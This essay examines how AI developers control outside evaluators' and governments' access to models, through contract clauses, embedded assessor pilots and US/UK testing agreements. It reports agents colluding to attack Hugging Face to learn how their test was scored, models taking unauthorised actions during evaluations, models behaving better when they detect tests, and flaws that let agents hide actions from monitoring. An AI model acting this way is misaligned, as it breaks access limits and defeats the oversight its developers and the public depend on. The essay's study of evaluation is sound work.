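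Evaluators need deeper access to draw conclusions about a model's safety, partly because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a deceptive model behaves well whenever it notices a test, watching more of its good behaviour would not help much. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that external evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access.

By choosing the level of access, a developer also limits how confident an honest outside evaluator can be. An evaluator with AL1 access and four days must fill its report with caveats, while the developer's staff, who have had the model for months, can write about it much more confidently. A minister who reads both accounts may well trust the more confident one, even if the two teams are equally skilled. Control over the model can therefore lead others to defer to the developer even if it never refuses a request.

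### OpenAI's contract clauses

An evaluator also needs permission to tell people what it found. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published that November, reproduces excerpts from the company's agreements with outside organisations that test its models before release. The excerpts are illustrative and may not all come from the same contract. Their main provisions are these:

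- OpenAI's confidential information includes its non-public models and everything they output. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released that version by the date on which the evaluator proposes to publish.
- The evaluator's own work product is confidential too, and so are the terms of the agreement.
- The evaluator may use its work for non-commercial research and publication, but must first submit it to OpenAI and get approval in writing.

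Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. It does not cover non-commercial research results obtained from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. An evaluator may also disclose what a law or court order requires, but must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model can guide an amateur through an attack on a power grid. The evaluator tested a version without safeguards, which OpenAI sometimes supplies so that evaluators can see what a model can do without them. The conversations are confidential because they are outputs of a non-public model, and the evaluator's analysis of them is confidential because it is work product.

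The evaluator writes a report and asks OpenAI for approval. The published excerpts set no deadline for an answer and don't require OpenAI to give reasons. If OpenAI refuses, the evaluator probably can't announce the refusal either, because the definition of confidential information is broad enough to cover what the evaluator learns through the work.

A month later, OpenAI releases the model with its safeguards on. The evaluator may now test the public version, but that version refuses questions about power grids. The original finding is still confidential because the version without safeguards is still unreleased. A finding about an early version that OpenAI had trained further before release would also stay confidential. After two years the evaluator could publish anything that was not a trade secret, but by then the model would be largely outdated.

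The clauses therefore restrict publication of results from the most informative tests for the longest time. Evaluators can publish results from the ordinary public product soonest, but outsiders could have obtained those without an agreement.

OpenAI says that non-disclosure agreements let it share information it would otherwise withhold, and that sensitive forms of access need strict security. It says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and intellectual property, and to make sure they are factually accurate.

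The security argument is a good one, because nobody should publish step-by-step instructions for attacking a power grid, even if they would strengthen a report. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it returns, so the worry about intellectual property is also real. But OpenAI doesn't need a veto to ensure that a report is accurate. The evaluator could send OpenAI a draft, correct any mistakes, and publish OpenAI's objections alongside any findings still in dispute.

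A single requirement for approval also makes it hard to tell whether a developer blocked publication for these reasons or to avoid embarrassment. OpenAI points out that METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have published evaluations of its models after review, so it does approve some. How often it refuses is unknown, because the clauses that allow a refusal would also keep it confidential.

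OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. METR accepts no compensation for its assessments. But access to the next model may be an evaluator's most valuable asset, and the published clauses do not guarantee it.

### What the evaluators reported

Even a well-regarded evaluator with good access may rely on the developer's word. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its evaluation of GPT-5, in which an automated review of the model's reasoning helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR was also confident that its measurements were not misleading partly because of OpenAI's answers to a list of questions, which METR called an assurance checklist. A ministry that relied on METR's conclusion would therefore have been relying indirectly on OpenAI as well.

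METR got deeper access in 2026 through a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies let it test internal models, read their chains of thought and review non-public evidence about how well the companies control their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examines whether agents inside these companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Because METR assesses the companies on a regular schedule that isn't tied to launches, the report can cover models that never go on sale.

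Some of the evidence came from a METR employee who spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. METR says the employee found several novel vulnerabilities. Testing a released model would not have revealed them, because they were weaknesses in the company's own systems. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the depth of access and breadth of analysis let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

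In return for access, METR had to negotiate with the companies over the evidence. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence could be published, according to METR's summary in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Readers could not see all the evidence behind METR's conclusion, so they had to trust METR's judgement of the rest.

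Apollo Research defends this kind of arrangement on the grounds that an independent third party can look at sensitive material and report only its conclusion, which lends credibility to the developer's claims without exposing secrets. That seems right, provided the evaluator has a good reputation and is free to reach the opposite conclusion. It also means that people are deferring to METR or Apollo on a question these evaluators could examine only with the developer's permission.

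Evaluators can sometimes change what a developer says about itself. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether its models might cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR published its original review, an updated one, and an appendix on the process and the differences between them, so readers could compare its views before and after its discussions with Anthropic. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated review anticipated, and promised a further review if other changes affected its opinions.

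More access doesn't always give an outside evaluator a clear answer. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June 2026, was also done in partnership with the developer. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. For this model it arrived at three incompatible figures and did not regard them as robust. To its credit, METR published all three, but the evaluation did not produce a better number to replace the developer's account.

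After the July break-in at Hugging Face, two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI to investigate how the agents had behaved, but they had little time. They had two days on site at first and came back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR's August report found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the agents' test was scored.

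Reading everything in six eight-hour days would have required the three investigators to get through about eight messages or files a minute. They instead delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned had much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones calls the result "not exactly a complete study", which is fair. The public still learned far more from it than Hugging Face could have learned from its own servers, and the investigators were frank about their methods.

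At about the same time, METR and Redwood ran a second exercise at OpenAI, which became public on 22 October. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Another was a potential way for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to bypass security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions.

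OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers, from METR and Redwood, had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information and could not independently disclose what it redacted. OpenAI said that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The exercise began the day after OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so the public had some interest in how well its monitoring worked. For the ten weeks between the end of the exercise and the summary, governments and reporters discussed OpenAI's safeguards without any public account of these vulnerabilities.

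There is a good case for some delay, because publishing a way round a monitoring system before the developer has repaired it could help other people or agents exploit the weakness. That delay could end once the repair was finished, but the limits on publishing the full report and disclosing the redactions had no such end date.

### Inside the company

By September 2026, evaluators and developers were discussing a more ambitious arrangement, in which embedded evaluators would work inside a company with access to some of its staff, systems and records. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed it in an essay on 12 September, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, pledged to match it with "employee-like access". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ten days later OpenAI published four priority areas and seven principles for outside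 assessors. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before anyone published them.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, said that under the accord the signatories "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that gave its assessors very little access would face embarrassment but no penalty.

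On 15 October, Anthropic said it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI had worked with the first two before. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs.

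Transluce published its terms at length in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research outlined its own in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes further terms from Apollo's and OpenAI's announcements. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, also gives details of Anthropic's arrangement.

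| Evaluator | Duration | Scope | Contact with staff | Redactions | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | From October 2026 | Models, risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues working on risk | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture | No prior approval; METR may describe redactions and dispute them |
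| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Whether models try to subvert the methods used to align or control them | Staff selected by OpenAI; Apollo may suggest others | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports; Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI | First phase, from November 2026 | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | No specific terms reported | Confidential information | After OpenAI's redactions |
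| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce controls its report, but may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | From November 2026 | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information | Some findings as the work proceeds |

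METR has a much broader remit at Anthropic than at OpenAI. At Anthropic it can look into the company's risks and practices in general. At OpenAI its first assessment covers a single run of reinforcement learning, the company's largest so far. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards whatever scored well. METR may set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI says in a footnote that this assessment is "less expansive" than METR's own proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. The scope of a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring had not yet been agreed.

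METR evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its competence can't explain a difference between the two evaluations. If METR can say more about Anthropic than about OpenAI next year, that will be largely because of what each company allowed. This is close to a real version of the Red and Blue case. For these evaluators, the parts of premise 2 about who gets access and how deep that access goes seem well supported.

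Anthropic's arrangement with METR weakens the part about publication, because METR no longer needs approval to publish. But Anthropic keeps this control over some other evaluators. It is setting up three tiers of outside assessment, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier may also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

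Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is somewhat generous because, unlike a bank, the developer can choose its examiners, decide which tier they belong to, and dismiss them if it changes its mind.

Even with Anthropic's short list of redactions, there could be disputes about architecture. A design that makes a model's reasoning harder for humans to see, as Astra's reportedly does, could be both a trade secret and the most important safety fact in a report. If Anthropic redacted a similar detail, METR could at least tell the public what kind of information was missing and whether it thought the redaction was justified.

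Under the most unusual restriction at OpenAI, Apollo may not publish information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

This reasonably protects OpenAI from having a junior engineer's misunderstanding reported as fact. But if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, and no surviving log confirmed it, the public could hear about it only if OpenAI agreed that it happened. On that point, Apollo would be passing on OpenAI's account instead of providing an independent one.

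Transluce's pilot has a different gap. Its staff will have access to at least one internal-only model, including its raw chain of thought, but they may publish results only on released models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight committee. So people outside management will learn how the internal model behaved, but the public and most governments will not, and they have no other way to check internal models.

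### "Employee-like" access

Critics quickly objected that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October also regard the terms as a retreat.

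Von Arx argues that talking with employees helps evaluators find their blind spots. An evaluator can request a document only if it has some idea it exists, and people often find out through a casual remark at lunch. Approved contacts may be honest and still know nothing about the problem that matters.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and they have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

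The critics are right that OpenAI hasn't kept the promise. Transluce, which negotiated its terms with the company and has no obvious reason to belittle its own project, says that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. In its reply, OpenAI explains why the terms might be sensible but doesn't claim that they match what Altman offered.

It is less clear whether OpenAI should have kept it. AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to their rivals, and METR now has six people inside Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several developers may also pass on know-how without meaning to. But Anthropic faces the same risk from METR's work at OpenAI and still gave METR much broader access. Charnock and colleagues also think developers can probably manage the risk with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary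 accounts, records of which files a visitor opens, and rooms that documents cannot leave.

The pilots may also grow, as OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. thezvi welcomes all four collaborations but says that they don't meet Altman's commitment and that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. A government deciding whether to rely on OpenAI's promises would probably rather know whether the company keeps them than whether one set of tests has good coverage.

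Access can also affect competence over time. Apollo Research argues that developers have more context about their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly build up, but that evaluators who work with many developers can pool expertise in detecting deception. An evaluator that developers keep admitting will improve and pull ahead of an equally talented group that they keep refusing. The argument that control produces authority depends on the possibility that outsiders are as able as the developer but lack its standing. After a few years of selective admission, the excluded group might actually be less able, and preferring the favoured evaluator's judgement would look like ordinary respect for expertise.

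### Publishing that something is missing

Between 2025 and the end of 2026, evaluators gained more freedom to disclose the conditions of their work. The clauses that OpenAI published in November 2025 made even the terms of the agreement confidential. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood could not disclose OpenAI's redactions. By November, Apollo had secured what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce will report which access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

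A notice that a finding has been redacted is stronger evidence of damaging content when the developer rarely withholds harmless material. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 findings, of which 20 would damage the developer. The developer redacts 90 per cent of the damaging findings and, because harmless findings can also contain trade secrets, 30 per cent of the others. That makes 18 damaging redactions and 24 harmless ones. A ministry that learns of a redaction should put the chance that it hides something damaging at 18 in 42, or about 43 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a finding picked at random.

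If the developer also redacts 90 per cent of the harmless findings, 18 of the 90 redacted findings are damaging. That is again 20 per cent, so the ministry learns nothing from the notice. A developer could make the right to announce redactions nearly worthless by redacting almost everything.

Narrow limits on what a developer can redact matter as much as the evaluator's right to describe what is missing. Anthropic has limited the kinds of information it can ask METR to remove, so it would struggle to hide a damaging finding among hundreds of routine redactions. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything about an unreleased model. OpenAI has promised Apollo not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. That helps, but an unfavourable finding about an unreleased model will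 usually contain something confidential as well, so OpenAI could often give another reason for removing it.

If a disagreement arises, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or raise its concerns with the committee directly. It can't appeal to anyone outside OpenAI and its foundation, though it can tell the public that the restrictions significantly affected its conclusions.

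An evaluator with these rights weakens only part of the control that premise 2 describes. The developer can less easily pass off a partial account as complete, but it can still keep the withheld fact secret. If a ministry wants to know whether OpenAI's internal model evades monitoring, it won't find out by learning that Transluce was not allowed to say.

Developers may accept this loss of control because it makes people more willing to believe them. An evaluation that the developer could have suppressed is weak evidence in its favour, since a bad one might never have appeared. A favourable report from METR therefore helps Anthropic more when Anthropic has given up its veto. This complicates the claim that informational authority rests on control, because if governments believe Anthropic more after it gives up its veto, the veto was reducing its authority.

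A notice can also ease what Cen and colleagues call the "privatization of proof", because it helps a government justify asking for more. An official who reads that OpenAI declined a request from Transluce, and that this changed Transluce's conclusions, has a specific reason to make the same request. The official may also have legal powers or government contracts to back the request. At the end of November, Transluce had not started work on site, so nobody knew how many of its requests OpenAI would decline.

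## Testing agreements with government institutes

The UK AISI and the US centre both get early access to unreleased models through voluntary testing agreements, which on paper look much like those that private evaluators negotiate. They rely on these agreements even though governments can cancel contracts, restrict exports and pass laws, while METR and Transluce can only request access. If anyone can examine an unreleased model against the developer's wishes, it should be a government, so premise 2 should be weakest here.

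### What an agreement provides

The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. NIST's announcement of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes what the agreements cover. The centre can evaluate a model before and after its public release and do research with the developer. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The centre can test models in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The centre also shares information with developers, who can choose whether to use it to improve their products.

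Access to versions without safeguards may be the most valuable part of these agreements. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint assessment that AISI and the US centre published in July 2026. It compared Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with leading closed models. In one test, the models attacked a simulated corporate network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and the leading American models completed 28.5. The testers ran the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do.

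In classified testing, the government can draw on secret knowledge that developers usually lack. A developer's staff may not know how foreign spies attack power stations, or which flaws officials have found in military networks. A tester who knows these things might notice that an apparently harmless answer supplies information an attacker would need. The government may therefore be better than the developer at judging what the model's answers mean on these subjects, even though the developer has the model.

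If the centre finds that a model without its safeguards can guide an amateur through an attack on a power grid, it can tell the developer and warn other agencies. But NIST's description includes no right for the centre to demand a model, block its release or publish the finding. It also leaves out how long the centre has to test a model and whether it can see the model's internal activity. As far as the public terms show, the developer could release the model the next day, though it would have good reasons to fix the problem first.

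If the centre could block a release, a model's release would be some evidence that the centre had found nothing terrible. Because the centre has no such right, a model that did badly in testing can be released on the same schedule as one that did well. Readers who take "tested by the government" to mean "approved by the government" therefore give the developer credit that the agreement doesn't justify.

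### From two companies to five

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first US agreements in August 2024, when the centre was called the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a move away from regulation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But testing continued, and in May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements. Tom's Hardware counts these five as all the major American developers, though that leaves out Meta.

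A spokesperson said that the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST says that it renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Anthropic accepted new terms despite a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply chain risk in March after it refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. Two lawsuits were still unresolved in May. Anthropic may have wanted the testing for its own reasons or been unwilling to risk another dispute with Washington, and the agreement would be called voluntary in either case.

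NIST said in May that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The number of pre-release tests could be well below 40, because NIST's preceding sentence also mentions assessments after release, and Axios notes that the centre had published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST doesn't give a breakdown by company or say how often a developer declined to supply something.

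The centre does this work on $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία* gives a roughly consistent figure for AISI of £66 million a year, out of £240 million that the British government committed in 2025. If the US centre had received $10 million a year since August 2024 and spent it all on evaluations, it would have had roughly $400,000 for each one.

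Staffing, as well as money, limits the centre's competence. People who know how to test these models have often worked for the companies that make them, so a government that wants experts without such ties has very few to choose from. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to run the centre. He was in the job for four days. Tom's Hardware reports that White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director.

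### The US centre stops publishing

The public learns how a model behaved in an institute's tests only from what the institute or the developer discloses. In the United States, the difference between what the institute knows and what the public knows became much larger in June 2026.

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed people who said that the following week officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. They also said that the centre was still evaluating models internally and that the White House had told it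 to remove its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3, published on 23 July, was an exception to this silence. But Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, and Moonshot had promised to release the full weights within days. The assessment was of little use to people who wanted to know about unreleased American models, where the centre's access gave it information that outsiders could not get themselves.

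By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. On 8 November, Associated Press reported that the centre had still not resumed publishing its research, five months after the instruction that the *Journal* described. Associated Press reported no public explanation from any official, and the White House did not answer its specific questions about the centre.

The centre's independence had also become less clear. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Two former officials later told Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts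 rest on unnamed sources. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, since the centre could easily gain influence within the government while becoming less useful to everyone else.

The centre has decent reasons for some secrecy. A report that explains exactly how a model broke into a network could help somebody repeat the attack, and a classified test loses its value if developers can train for it. But neither reason prevents the centre from stating in one sentence that it tested a model, for how long, and whether it found anything that the developer's account left out.

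OpenAI wanted the centre to have more power. It discussed preserving the centre's role with officials, and in June it publicly called for the centre to get more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI may have wanted the credibility a company gains when a competent outsider examines its models. Or it may have preferred civilian testers it already knew to security officials who might slow its releases. The *Journal*'s report somewhat supports the second explanation, because analysts told the paper that developers might change their release plans if they feared national-security officials would consider their models too risky.

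AISI is more forthcoming, and in the autumn of 2026 it was a better source than the US government for a government's view of American models. According to reporter.gr, AISI announced in August 2026 that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions during its evaluations, including attacking websites and trying to insert malicious code. It has also published results on Claude Mythos Preview. The August announcement was unfavourable to both companies, so AISI evidently has some freedom to publish such findings about developers whose cooperation it needs.

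### The framework that only companies had read

The June order also told the government to create a voluntary framework for testing the most capable new models, or "covered frontier models". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that the order provides for classified benchmarks of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and stresses that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or pre-clearance of model releases. Developers could give the government access to their models for up to 30 days under the framework, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

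Thirty days would be generous by the standards of outside evaluation, since AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still be within it.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in form but points to the institutions behind it, including benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. The centre had been evaluating models before release all along, so the paper can't be quite right to describe the order as the administration's first direct engagement with such evaluations. The order instead changed which part of the government would do the testing, and some officials complained to the *Journal* that it gave a new group the centre's existing job. Security agencies are used to keeping their findings secret, and analysts told the *Journal* that the centre's practice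 of sharing its work was unlikely to continue if those agencies took more control.

The administration finished the framework by its early August deadline, and a White House official confirmed this without describing the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests measure whether a model can be used for hacking. Their stated purpose does not cover many other questions about a model, such as whether it could help with biological weapons. The White House declined to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

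Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large developers had read the unpublished framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it. They object partly because a small company can't prepare for a test whose rules only its larger rivals know. They also object because the public learns very little from hearing that a model completed the government's review if nobody outside knows what counts as a failure.

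According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, with no sign of when it might be released. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive".

Altman's remark illustrates how government secrecy can strengthen a developer's position by making it the main public source on the government's review of its own product. The public knew that the government had reviewed Astra because OpenAI's chief executive said so, and his description of how it went was the only one available. A productive process could mean that the testers found nothing, that they found a great deal and OpenAI fixed it, or that OpenAI benefited in a way that had little to do with safety. The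 officials who ran the review could have said which, but they published nothing.

Government officials who ran the tests have their own evidence of what happened and need not take Altman's word for it. If they accept OpenAI's account because the results support it, they are being persuaded rather than deferring to the company. The agreements can therefore reduce deference among a small group of officials, but everyone else, including most members of Congress, remains as dependent on developers as before.

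### The dispute over British access

AISI's agreements are with developers, most of which are American. In September 2026 it became clear that a third party could interfere.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI did not have access to Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's newest restricted model. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it, according to The Indian Express. He added that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

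Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* quotes the announcement in Greek. AISI and Anthropic, which both had direct knowledge, therefore confirmed that AISI lacked the model, but neither explicitly said that the US government had ordered this.

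On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Citing a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, it traced the request to Cairncross's office. The official said the aim was to ensure American systems were secure before partners got the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An unnamed British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. The request is well sourced, but nobody has confirmed it on the record.

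AISI had tested Astra before release only weeks earlier, which is a little hard to reconcile with the official's claim about "every" model. Perhaps the US government had finished with Astra by then and had no objection, or perhaps the policy was newer than the official implied. The 30 days in the June order may also be relevant. According to Morrison Foerster, the government's access comes before release to "other trusted partners", which suggests that the US government always meant to have access first. If AISI counts as one of those partners, the request to OpenAI and Anthropic was an application of the order.

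Reports also differ on which models the request covered. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links it to Claude Opus 5.5 and to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Mint links it to Mythos 5.1. AISI could still test the launched models like any other customer, and would lose only early access and any version without safeguards, but it could not test Mythos 5.1 at all.

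On 11 October, *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so that American developers could again give AISI early access. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about this, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* adds that the change followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. *The Telegraph* is the source for both the reversal and the lobbying.

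The next day Narayan confirmed on the record that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He said that, after talks with the US, he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest models. When asked about lost access, he said that a country using somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access.

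Narayan's statement is weak evidence of a reversal. The reported request was to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Gemini 4 Argon belongs to Google, so AISI could have had Argon throughout. Narayan didn't list the other models, so his statement doesn't establish that AISI had received Mythos 5.1. He also had reasons to sound cheerful. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had just used a trip to the United Nations to propose a leading role for AISI in global AI safety, and that proposal would be less convincing if the institute couldn't get the newest models.

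### Permission from the home government

These events suggest that premise 2, that the developer decides who may examine a model, is incomplete. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that for most countries the decisive party is the state where the developer is based, and that access is a privilege this state can withdraw in days, even from its allies. On their account, a developer controls its unreleased model only as long as its home government doesn't object.

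A developer can infer little from the word "voluntary" in one government document about the pressure it faces from the rest of the government. The best evidence for this is the Commerce Department's export order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody, as DiMolfetta reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026). Businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning. Less than two weeks earlier, the White House had stressed that its new order authorised no mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department's action didn't contradict that statement, because it relied on export controls rather than the new order.

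The same idea explains why a request alone seems to have been enough in September. Politico described the companies as choosing between withholding their models from AISI and risking the White House's displeasure. Anthropic had already seen what harm that displeasure could do. The idea also explains why Narayan reportedly lobbied Washington to get the models back, even though AISI's agreements were with the companies.

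The Commerce Department can bar every foreigner from a model without learning anything new about how the model behaves. To learn that, officials need the model itself and the developer's records, and the export order supplied neither. Under the testing agreements and the August framework, officials get these from the developer, which can decide what to offer and how much to explain.

This would explain the features of the US arrangements that are puzzling on the gatekeeper view. If the US government controlled developers' models, it would hardly need to promise developers confidentiality in return for access, or to describe companies as assessing their own models against its benchmarks. According to The Straits Times, Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which would be unnecessary if the government already saw everything.

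A government can trade one kind of power for the other, so the distinction isn't strict. Washington reportedly lifted its June restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to a framework for government access to its future models. If so, officials used their power to block customers' access to one model to gain access to later ones themselves. How much access they gained depends on unpublished terms. Access to a finished model for a few weeks would leave Anthropic in control of most of what the government knew. Access to internal test records and to models that Anthropic never plans to sell would be much harder to call voluntary.

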